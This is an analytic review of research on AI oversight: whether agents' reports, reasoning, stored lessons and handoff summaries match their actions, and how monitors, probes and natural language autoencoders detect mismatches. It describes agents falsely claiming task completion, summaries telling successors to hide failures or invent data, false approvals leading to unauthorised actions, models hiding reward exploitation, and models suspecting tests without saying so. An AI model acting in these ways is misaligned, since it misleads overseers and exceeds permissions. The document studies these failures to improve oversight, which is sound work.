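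Part of this trend follows from how repair is calculated. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, the log contains the whole plan, so everything the report shares with the plan is also in the log, and repair can't be positive. More generally, repair can't exceed Div × |P| / |R|, which rises with divergence. The paper checked that sequence lengths did not explain the trend, but this limit would remain. Pairing each plan and log with a report from a different session would show how much of the trend comes from the calculation.

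Differences in labelling could also look like drift. The paper assigned action types to plans and reports by keywords, but to tool calls by the tool's name and the command. Suppose the phrase "create a pull request" was labelled as writing, but the command that creates one was labelled as running a command. An agent that did what it planned would then seem to have abandoned its plan, and its accurate report would seem to match the plan instead of the log. Reports may well drift, but these measures can't show by how much.

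### Tying findings to the log

An omitted action may be important or trivial. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) looked for the decisions a user would want to verify. Their three-part benchmark, AgentMonBench, tests monitors, meaning language models that review another agent's work.

- In SpecGAP, the researchers delete conditions from a program's task document. The monitor has to find behaviour in the program that the document no longer specifies.
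- In SilentSwap, they make five changes to a program that contradict its documentation but still pass all the existing tests. For instance, a scoring program that should require an exact match might instead accept answers with a similar meaning.
- FeedbackTrace uses 100 real coding sessions, cut off just before the user gives feedback. The monitor has to identify the decision that needed checking, such as deleting saved data during a clean-up.

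Sun and colleagues organise the record for the monitor into an Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph. A fixed program that uses no language model labels each piece of evidence with an identifier and its source. It then groups the evidence into behaviours (for a session, each consists of a demand, an action and a response), groups related behaviours by task, and links the groups where the record shows a connection. The monitor reads the graph instead of the raw record and cites the evidence for each finding, so a person can go straight to the relevant log entry.

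The graph improved most scores for the eight models tested. On the real sessions, for example, Claude Sonnet 5's score for identifying the decision rose from 0.38 to 0.48. But no model scored above 0.52 on that measure, with or without the graph, so a user who read only the monitor's findings would still miss many decisions.

SilentSwap also shows why a true report can be inadequate. An agent that made one of these changes could truthfully report that all tests pass. The method links the monitor's findings to evidence, but it doesn't do the same for the agent's own claims. Requiring the agent to cite a log entry for every sentence of its report would make it much easier to check what the agent did, but not why it did it.

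### Driving plans that ignore the reasoning before them

Text that an agent writes before it acts might influence the action. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) tested this on models that drive a simulated car. The models receive camera images and a written summary of the car's speed, past positions and route. They write their reasoning about the scene and then the car's path for the next few seconds.

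The researchers trained versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model on about 50,000 examples, leaving out different parts of the input or output. The table shows their scores for three-second plans. The open-loop score compares the plan with what a human driver did, and the closed-loop score comes from letting the model drive in simulation.

| Version of the model | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
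|---|---|---|
| Images, written inputs and reasoning | 92.6 | 92.4 |
| No reasoning | 92.6 | 92.6 |
| No reasoning or images | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| With reasoning, no past positions | 82.8 | 87.9 |
| With reasoning, no written inputs | 54.6 | 79.2 |

A model that had no view of the road and wrote no reasoning did as well as one that had the view and wrote reasoning. Without the written inputs, the open-loop score fell sharply, and the average distance from the human driver's path grew from 0.33 to 2.26 metres. The closed-loop score fell much less, so the model could still drive to some extent.

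These versions show that a model can score well without reasoning, but they were trained separately, so a model trained to reason might still use its reasoning. To test that model directly, Song and colleagues replaced the driving decision in its reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene and let the model continue. Its scores were 92.4 and 92.2, almost the same as before. The path evidently did not depend much on the stated decision, which is the part an overseer would be most likely to read. It might still have depended on other parts of the reasoning, such as the description of the scene, which the researchers left in place.

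They also mirrored the car's recorded sideways movement, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right, and kept the images the same. This reversed the direction of the planned manoeuvre. In every case they inspected by hand, the written reasoning still gave correct reasons for the original direction while the planned path went the other way. They separately added a false sideways velocity equal to 10% of the car's speed. This moved the end of the planned path by an average of 5.9 metres, about twice as far as the false velocity alone would have carried the car. A driver should take speed into account, but a model that also relied on the images might have detected the conflict.

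The researchers' analysis of attention is much weaker evidence than the interventions. In the last layer, 27% of the path's attention went to the written inputs and 19% to the reasoning, but in both earlier layers they examined, the reasoning received more. This hardly fits their conclusion that the model plans almost exclusively from the written inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg had also already used attention as an example of an explanation that people trusted too early.

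The short horizon may partly explain the disconnect. A car's speed and recent path largely determine where it will be in three seconds, so reasoning can add little. The result might differ for a robot deciding whether to throw away a phone, because past movement doesn't help with that choice. However, further training that rewarded accurate paths did not restore the link in the driving model, and GPT-4o also followed falsified speeds while describing the scene correctly.

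### Choosing actions that fit the plan

If a robot's model doesn't reliably follow its plan, researchers can check its actions against the plan before the robot moves. Wu, Li and colleagues did this in *Do What You Say* (2025) with a simulated robot arm whose model writes a short plan, such as picking up the soup, and then produces motor commands. On familiar tasks, a model trained on their smallest dataset always planned correctly, and most failures came from the movements.

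Their method works in three stages whenever the model writes a new plan.

1. The model generates ten different sequences of actions for the same plan.
2. A simulator predicts the result of each sequence, up to the point where the model would plan again.
3. A vision-language model compares the predicted result with the written plan, and the robot carries out the first sequence that passes.

The method needs no extra training. It succeeded on 94–97% of the familiar tasks and improved on earlier methods by up to 15% on new combinations of familiar skills. When the researchers changed the background and camera angle, it succeeded 45% of the time, more than 17 percentage points above the next-best method.

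The check also makes the plan affect the agent's actions, which it might not have done before. If the plan had been to pick up the butter, the vision-language model would have rejected sequences that ended with the soup. Swapping in a different decision, where that had no effect on the driving model, would change the actions here, provided that one of the ten sequences carried out the new plan.

Wu and colleagues describe this as making the robot faithful to its reasoning, but they verify only the outcome. A robot that reached for the soup because it was the nearest object would also pass the check. The vision-language model sees only the first image of the episode and the predicted last one, so it could miss something the robot knocked over and put back in between. It also sometimes misjudges details, such as whether the gripper is holding an object. The experiments used copies of the simulated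 environment to predict what would happen, but a real robot would need a learned model or a digital replica of its surroundings, which would introduce its own errors.

### Whether the content of the reasoning matters

Removing an agent's reasoning can change its decision either because the decision depended on the reasoning's content or because the model behaves differently when it has no text to build on. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, separated these effects in an assistant that listens to a group conversation and decides at each point whether to speak. They used Qwen3-8B, which can decide directly or after writing out its reasoning.

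They first recorded the model's decision with its full reasoning. Then they cut the reasoning off halfway, which changed 27.7% of the decisions. Taken alone, this would suggest that the decision depends heavily on what the second half contains. But neutral filler of the same length in place of the reasoning changed 40.3%. The dependence gap is the difference:

gap = flips with filler − flips with half the reasoning = 0.403 − 0.277 = 0.126.

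The real first half preserved the original decision in 12.6 percentage points more cases than filler did, which is modest evidence that the content matters. The comparison with filler is necessary because anything that disrupts Qwen3-8B's reasoning pushes it towards speaking. Without reasoning, it speaks at 98.9% of the moments when it should stay silent, compared with 23.2% when it reasons first. Almost all the changed decisions were changes to speaking.

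Filler is an imperfect control because a block of neutral text may confuse the model more than an unfinished argument does. Coherent reasoning from a different conversation would be a closer match, much like the swapped decisions in the driving study.

Mendi and Bent also tried to train the model to depend on its reasoning. Three training runs rewarded only correct decisions, and their gaps were 0.046, −0.070 and 0.110. In the run with the negative gap, filler preserved decisions better than the model's own half-finished reasoning. Three other runs added a 30% bonus for a correct decision that would have been different if the reasoning had stopped early, and their gaps were 0.080, 0.110 and 0.063. The base model's gap was higher than all six of these gaps. Runs with the same reward differed so much that three runs of each kind are too few to show whether the bonus had any effect. A model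 could also earn the bonus if its decisions depended on some text being present, whatever the text contained.

Probes of the model's hidden states gave a clearer result. A score of 0.5 means a probe does no better than chance at telling "speak" from "stay silent", and 1 means it separates them perfectly. Before the reasoning began, the probe scored 0.66, about the same as a simple classifier that used only the words of the conversation. The score stayed near that level until three quarters of the way through the reasoning and reached 0.98 at the end. This is consistent with the model deciding while it reasons. But by the end, the model may already have written something like "I should stay silent", and the probe could be detecting those words. Mendi and Bent raise this problem for probes of the model's stated reasons, and it seems to apply to probes of its decisions as well.

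Requiring reasons also changed the quality of the decisions. A version trained to decide directly missed 7.9% of the moments when it should have spoken, while the base model with reasoning missed 57.9%. The directly trained version performed much worse when it had to reason first. An overseer who switches on reasoning to find out why the direct version speaks would therefore be studying a different policy.

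### Lessons from earlier tasks

Some agents keep written lessons from past tasks and read them before starting a new one. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such agents act on these lessons. The paper distinguishes raw experience (full records of earlier runs) from condensed experience (short lessons drawn from those records).

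One system, ReasoningBank, gives the agent its past experience only as condensed lessons. With Gemini-2.5-Flash as the underlying model, removing the lessons lowered the success rate on all four groups of web tasks. The researchers then altered key parts of the lessons, swapped the lessons for irrelevant advice, or replaced them with strings of symbols such as "%$#&". These changes made little difference and sometimes helped slightly. The agent seems to have benefited more from having text in that position, or from the text's format, than from its meaning.

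Removing the lessons usually made little difference in systems that also supplied full records. Removing the records or replacing them with unrelated ones usually lowered performance, except on some tasks that mainly required general knowledge. Larger models performed better overall but were still insensitive to changes in the lessons.

Zhao and colleagues measured success, which, like PRISM's win rate, can stay the same when the agent's behaviour changes. They also found that many lessons were vague. A lesson such as "check your work carefully" gives an agent little to follow, so corrupting it would have little effect even on an agent that reads its lessons closely. Still, the results suggest that an agent's lessons may not show how it makes decisions. If the cleaning robot's notes include "phones belong to somebody", the robot may be putting phones aside for another reason.

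### Notes for the next instance

When an agent runs out of room for its history, many systems have it write a summary, delete most of the history, and continue from the summary. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) studied what happens when this summary misstates what the agent is allowed to do. Chu cites OpenAI's finding that some summaries written during training contained instructions to hide failures or invent missing data. OpenAI flagged such instructions in 2.15% of the summaries from one model and 0.27% from another.

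In Chu's experiments, the next instance of the agent, called the successor, received only the general instructions and the summary, not the user's original request. The summary was therefore almost the only way for information to pass between the two instances, although the successor could still learn more by using its tools. Each task also had a ledger of which actions were allowed, forbidden or in need of approval, so Chu could check the summary against it.

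Two small open-weight models wrote most of the summaries. In one set of new tasks, 1.2% of Qwen3-8B's summaries and 2.4% of gpt-oss-20b's included a restriction that did not exist. Another 0.1% and 1.3%, respectively, included an approval that the agent did not have. In one case, a man approved renaming a folder and then withdrew his approval, but the summary still listed the renaming as approved with a condition.

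These rates depend on two copies of a language model, which read only the summaries that a set of rules had flagged and so would miss anything the rules missed. Chu labelled 60 items from an earlier set by hand and found six of the seven problems that both copies had confirmed, plus 12 more that they had not.

To test whether the false sentences affected the successor, Chu restored each task to the moment of the handoff and ran the successor four times with the original summary and four times with each false sentence replaced by neutral filler. For false restrictions, Chu measured whether the successor asked for confirmation, and for false approvals, whether it did something it was not allowed to do.

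| False sentences | Original summary | Neutral filler |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictions, development tasks | 251 of 256 runs | 151 of 256 |
| Restrictions, planned test on new tasks | 126 of 148 | 119 of 148 |
| Restrictions, follow-up | 121 of 156 | 106 of 156 |
| Approvals, two follow-ups combined | 24 of 120 | 7 of 120 |
| Approvals, later set | 17 of 48 | 11 of 48 |

Restrictions had a large effect in the development tasks, but it did not reappear in the test Chu had planned in advance (p = 0.58). The follow-up found a smaller effect (p = 0.027), but it came mostly from one model and disappeared when Chu left out either of two groups of similar tasks. There is therefore only weak evidence outside the development tasks that false restrictions influence the successor.

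False approvals look more dangerous. In the combined follow-ups, replacing false approvals removed most of the unauthorised actions, while replacing other sentences did not reduce the number (25 of 120). With the full history, the successor took no unauthorised action in any of the 120 runs. But Chu decided to combine these sets after seeing the results, and no single set showed a significant effect. All the improvement came from gpt-oss-20b on four types of task.

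In most of the new tasks, the agent had asked for permission to act on the wrong target, and the system had refused. In the summary, this refusal became a general need for approval. Removing this false restriction changed little. The successor still did not know which target was allowed, which was probably one reason it often asked anyway. When Chu rewrote the sentence to state the true permission, including the target, the number of runs with a request in the planned test fell from 126 to 43.

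On the development tasks, most of the false restrictions seem to have begun before the agent wrote its summary. In 46 of 64 cases, the agent's earlier reasoning had already linked approval with the action, often as a guess. Chu replaced a vague sentence in the general instructions, "Some actions need approval", with one explaining that only actions named in the rules or the user's request need approval. The share of summaries with a false restriction fell from 5.0% to 1.8% on the development tasks and from 1.8% to 0.3% on the new ones. The agents asked for the approvals they needed about as often as before. The new sentence was true in these tasks because every approval requirement was written down. In an office where people expect a cleaning robot to ask before throwing away a phone, even if nobody has told it to, the same sentence could lead the robot not to ask.

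## Text descriptions produced from an agent's internal activity

An agent's internal state may contain a reason that its report leaves out. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (May 2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic published a method for turning such states into English, the natural language autoencoder (NLA). It describes activations, the hidden states that a language model computes at each token (a word or part of a word). They built the method for language models in general, not to summarise an agent's choices. It writes hundreds of tokens about each token it examines, so its output for a full night of a cleaning robot's work would itself need to be summarised.

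### From activation to text and back

The method uses three copies of the same language model. The target is the model under study and never changes. The verbaliser turns activations into text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into activations. Training repeats four steps.

1. The target reads some text, and the researchers save its activation h at one token, scaled to length one.
2. The verbaliser receives h in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes an explanation z.
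3. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one h came from, reads z and produces a vector ĥ(z).
4. The reconstructor's weights change to reduce the squared error, and reinforcement learning rewards the verbaliser for explanations that led to a small error.

Both models therefore work to minimise

L = E‖h − ĥ(z)‖².

The paper reports the result as the fraction of variance explained,

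FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The finished NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8, so their squared error was 20–40% of what guessing the average would give.

L does not require the explanation to be readable, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the FVE went up. The researchers prevented this by first training both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which had to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a snippet. This training alone brought the FVE to about 0.3–0.4. During reinforcement learning, a penalty kept the verbaliser close to this starting point. The explanations are readable largely because they began as imitations of Claude's guesses, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that these guesses introduce unknown biases.

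### Informative explanations with invented details

The researchers tested whether explanations became more informative during training by having another model answer questions from the explanations alone. Scores rose on all five kinds of test, though sometimes only slightly. For Opus 4.6, accuracy at classifying the original text rose from 83% to 86%. The researchers note that a model with the original text would probably do well on these tests too. The tests can therefore show that one NLA is better than another, but not that either reveals anything a reader of the text would miss.

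Many specific claims were false. One explanation for a text about Korean historical records named a source, the Joseon Wangjo Sillok, that the text didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. Deleting a true claim usually harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. All these checks concern claims about the input text. Claims about what the model is planning may be just as unreliable, and there is no known answer to check them against.

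An intervention gives some evidence about plans. Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the explanation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the explanation, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the resulting vectors to the model's activation. This changed the rhyme about half the time, with the model ending the next line in "mouse" or "house". But replacing the whole activation with the reconstruction from the edited text did not change what Opus 4.6 wrote, which suggests that the text and the reconstructor together lose something the model needs.

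### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs while testing Opus 4.6 before its release. In one test, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool that the testers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model answered 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The NLA explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that result. They referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

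Attribution graphs, which estimate how much each internal feature contributes to an output, also showed that the earlier answer contributed more than the tool's. Much of the support for the account comes from these graphs. The NLA helped the researchers decide what to look for, as it did when early versions of Opus 4.6 answered English questions in Russian and other languages. Its explanations showed the model treating the user as a Russian speaker long before it replied, and the researchers later found training examples with translated questions and untranslated answers.

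The audit also looked for signs that the model suspected a test without saying so. The researchers sampled 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if the explanation for any of them referred to an evaluation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports rates of 16% in a test of destructive actions while coding, 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and under 1% in ordinary conversations. The model never voiced suspicion in the destructive-actions test. Making test prompts more realistic generally lowered the rate, and steering the model's activations towards or away from the idea of being tested raised or lowered it, as expected.

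Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using these rates for comparisons, not as probabilities that the model believes it is being tested. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, suspicion appeared in the NLA's explanations less often than the model expressed it openly, probably because 50 tokens covered so little of a long response. The count also includes explanations that show only recognition of a benchmark's format. A model could recognise the format without changing its behaviour, so the rates don't show that suspicion affected its decisions.

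### Identifying an activation without describing it

The reconstructor only needs to identify which activation the verbaliser was given. Suppose the verbaliser writes "a street in Paris" whenever the robot is looking at a phone and "a street in Rome" whenever it is looking at a wrapper. The reconstructor can learn this convention and rebuild both activations perfectly, even though every explanation is false. The central objection in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) is that good reconstruction shows that a text contains enough information to identify an activation, not that the text describes it correctly.

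*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that explanations from Chalnev's independent version of the method could be matched to the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this mostly as confirmation that the cycle worked, not that the explanations were good. Simple linear probes classified the same activations better than the explanations did.

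Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for hidden codes by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, which is good evidence against a code that depends on word order or exact phrasing. It doesn't rule out the convention above, because a French translation of "a street in Paris" still mentions Paris. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) compares the score of the reconstructor trained alongside the verbaliser with that of an independent one. A large gap would point to conventions that only the trained pair shares.

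An NLA can reconstruct activations well even when its training starts from false descriptions. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers trained two NLAs for the small model Qwen2.5-7B, one starting from Claude's usual guesses and the other from summaries that Claude had deliberately made false. Their reconstruction accuracy was similar, with FVEs of 0.70 and 0.68, but a judge model rated 7.6% of the first NLA's claims as true of the text, compared with 0.7% of the second's. The first NLA's rate had been 21% when reinforcement learning began, so its claims became less accurate as its reconstruction improved.

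Part of the explanation may be that even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the snippet correctly, which helps the reconstructor a lot. Encouragingly, when the experimenters added the same sentence about destroying Carthage to every starting summary, training removed it within 100 steps. The sentence was identical in every summary, so it took up space without helping to identify anything. Training removes text that is useless for reconstruction, but a false claim can be useful if it varies with the activation.

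Lek and colleagues found the same mixture in the NLAs that Anthropic released for four open models. A judge model given only an explanation picked the true continuation of a text out of ten candidates 97–99% of the time. But 76–93% of the explanations' claims contradicted the text or weren't supported by it. The second range may overstate the problem, since a correct claim about what the model was thinking would also count as unsupported if the text didn't imply it.

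One example suggests how false claims can be informative. The text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the explanation contained the names "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". All three are wrong, but two have endings that resemble Grizzell, and this similar spelling may help the reconstructor. Translating the explanation into French would not change the names.

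Lek and colleagues trained their own NLAs for three open models and found that false claims and writing defects increased with the FVE, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.96. Anthropic, by contrast, had found a roughly constant rate of false claims. The high correlations are weak evidence of a causal link, because any two quantities that rise steadily during training will correlate.

They also proved that the training objective ignores some true information. If μ(z) is the average of the activations that fit an explanation z, the lowest expected error is

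2 − 2‖μ(z)‖.

Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. The explanation "north or south" correctly rules out half of the possibilities. But north and south average to zero, so the lowest error is 2, the same as with no explanation, and the verbaliser gets no reward.

Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and rewards explanations that help it remove the noise. For example, if the noisy copy lies between north and east, the explanation "north or south" is enough for the reconstructor to choose north. In the three models, Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in useful information while limiting the growth in false claims. Lek and colleagues caution that it can still reward claims the text doesn't support.

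### Whose knowledge the text contains

The verbaliser is a language model, so its text may come from its own knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two earlier methods of putting activations into words. They define privileged information as anything that is available only from a model's internal states and not from its inputs and outputs. They gave the verbaliser activations from a model that had read a country's name, and asked the verbaliser questions such as which currency the country uses.

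They compared this with a model that was given the question and the original text but no activations. With Llama 3.1 8B, the text-only model and the better of the two verbalisers each answered 64% of the questions correctly, and the other verbaliser answered 38%. With Ministral 8B, the text-only model scored 68%, and the verbalisers scored 61% and 27%. High scores on these questions are therefore no evidence that a verbaliser reveals anything about the target. In a further experiment, the verbaliser had information that the target lacked, and its answers often came from that information.

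An auditing game at Anthropic was a harder test, because the answer wasn't in the prompts. The researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented Oxford study of errors in reward models, the models that score answers during training. They then trained it to exploit those errors, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. An auditing agent had to discover the common cause of the odd behaviour. With an NLA and no access to the training data, it succeeded 12–15% of the time, compared with under 3% when it used other interpretability tools.

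Some explanations named the Oxford study. But the researchers had made the verbaliser from a copy of the altered Haiku, so it had also learned about the study and might have supplied the name from memory. The name would still help an auditor find out what the model has learned, but not why it added chocolate to a particular recipe, because the study may have played no part in that choice.

Some evidence suggests that memory isn't the whole explanation. NLAs trained on a later layer did not produce terms about reward models, as they might have if the verbaliser were relying only on memory. A direct control would be to give the same verbaliser activations from an unaltered Haiku. If its output still mentioned the study, the name couldn't have come from the activation.

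Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the verbaliser is a black box. Nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a given sentence, and the verbaliser could infer things that the activation doesn't contain. It may also be unable to put some information into words.

### A signal that the agent doesn't follow

A correct description of an activation can still fail to explain the agent's choice. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that make unnecessary calls to tools such as calculators and search engines. They built 18 kinds of task at three levels of difficulty, from adding small numbers to looking up invented facts. They judged that a model needed a tool for a task if it failed when made to answer without one.

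They then trained a linear probe to predict this from the model's hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Given one task that needed a tool and one that didn't, the probe ranked them correctly 89–96% of the time across six models. The models' actual tool use was much less selective. Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 tool calls on 750 easy tasks, most of which it could have solved without a tool.

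"Already know" in the title is a generous reading, because the probe might be detecting surface signs of difficulty, such as very long numbers. A second probe, trained only to separate easy tasks from hard ones, was less useful for one of the models at a similar number of tool calls, but Sun and colleagues concede that this doesn't rule out surface cues. The first probe's ranking accuracy dropped to between 67% and 80% on six sets of ordinary questions that it had not trained on.

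Sun and colleagues also used the probe's prediction to choose an opening sentence for the model's response, saying whether the model needed a tool. Tool calls fell by 38% on average and accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, though for Llama 3.1 8B accuracy fell from 79.5% to 69.7%. This shows that the models could use the information once it was in the text, but not that they had been using it before. An overseer who relied on the probe might report that the agent saw no need for a calculator for an easy sum, even though the agent then called one.

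*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) trained separate probes for whether a tool is necessary and whether the model will call one. The probes could read the call from many layers and token positions, and changing the hidden state could reverse it. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) also tested signals for the action by intervening on them, as interchange interventions do. Adding the difference between two tools' typical activations switched the call to the intended tool in 56–78% of the pairs tested, depending on the model. Changing the call by altering a signal is better evidence that the signal is part of how the agent decides than reading it with a probe.

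Such a decision can form before the agent writes its reasons. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could sometimes read the decision to call a tool before the model had produced any reasoning. Steering reversed the model's behaviour in 7–79% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark, and the model often went on to justify the new decision in its reasoning. Mendi and Bent's assistant seemed different, since its decision to speak was hard to read until late in its reasoning. How far written reasons lag behind a decision may well depend on the task.

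*How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) offers a possible explanation for the unnecessary calls. The instructions and tool descriptions around a request create a general tendency to call a tool, and the meaning of the request can suppress it. An agent might then represent a task as easy but still call a tool because the suppression was too weak. If so, "tools were available" would explain many calls better than anything about the task.

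### Detecting false claims of completion

A probe can also look for a mismatch between an agent's work and its report. Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, study agents that fail at a task but report success. Let φ_exec be 1 if the record shows that the agent completed the task as instructed and 0 if not, and let φ_report be 1 if the report claims completion. The report is unfaithful when

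φ_exec < φ_report.

An agent that can't open a file and guesses its contents meets this definition if it presents the guess as a finding, but not if it admits guessing. The definition also excludes reports that omit actions but correctly state whether the task was completed.

Their dataset, ACUD, contains 3,210 runs by three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, and 940 of the runs ended in a false claim of completion. For the failures, the researchers used an existing set of tasks in which files were missing or downloads could not work. For the successes, they had GPT-5.5 write similar tasks with working tools. People judged whether the reports on the failed tasks claimed success.

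The probe is a logistic regression on three concatenated hidden states, z = [h₁; h_recent; h_T]. The first comes from the start of the run, the second averages the hidden states over the last two or three steps before the report, and the third comes from just before the agent writes it. The probe's input doesn't include the report's text, so the probe can't rely on suspicious phrases in it.

The probe ranked a false report above a faithful one 91–93% of the time. Two language models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o-mini, served as judges. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the better judge but reached only 83–84% at best, even though it could read the report and at least part of the record of the run. However, unlike the judges, the probe had trained on labelled runs of the same kinds of task. Both judges are also much weaker than the best models of October 2026.

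A more serious problem is that the probe may be detecting something other than honesty. Every false report comes from a task that was impossible by design, while many faithful ones come from tasks that worked, so a probe that only recognised impossible tasks would still score well. The probe might even be picking up differences in wording between the existing tasks and those written by GPT-5.5.

Two of the results are consistent with this. Removing the hidden state from the first step lowered the probe's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, by 0.06 to 0.11. For Qwen3-8B, the estimated risk was already high early in the runs that ended in false reports. Testing the probe only on impossible tasks, where some agents admitted failure and others didn't, would show how much information the probe provides about the report itself.

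MCAIR also tries to correct the agent. When the risk score passes 0.5, the system prompts the agent to check whether the record supports its progress, and it repeats this check before the final report. The table gives the percentage of test-task runs that ended in a false claim of completion.

| Model and instruction | Without MCAIR | With MCAIR |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-12B, told not to give up | 57.9 | 18.4 |
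| Gemma3-12B, neutral | 57.9 | 19.3 |
| Gemma3-12B, told to report failures | 37.7 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, told not to give up | 80.9 | 19.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, neutral | 73.6 | 16.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, told to report failures | 33.1 | 9.8 |

The average fall is 40.6 percentage points, which Xu and colleagues report as 40.6%. Relative to the starting rates, the fall is about 71%. People judged these outcomes by reading the reports, so the improvement doesn't depend on the probe's scores. But the rates exclude incomplete runs, and the correction could have changed how many runs were incomplete.

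The improvement may also come more from the checking than from the probe. An agent that always audited its report, regardless of its risk score, might do as well. Comparing the two agents would show what the internal signal adds. Even a reliable risk score would only give an overseer a reason to open the log. If the cleaning robot reported "all desks sorted" and the score was high, the overseer would know to check the desks, but not which desk the robot had skipped or why.
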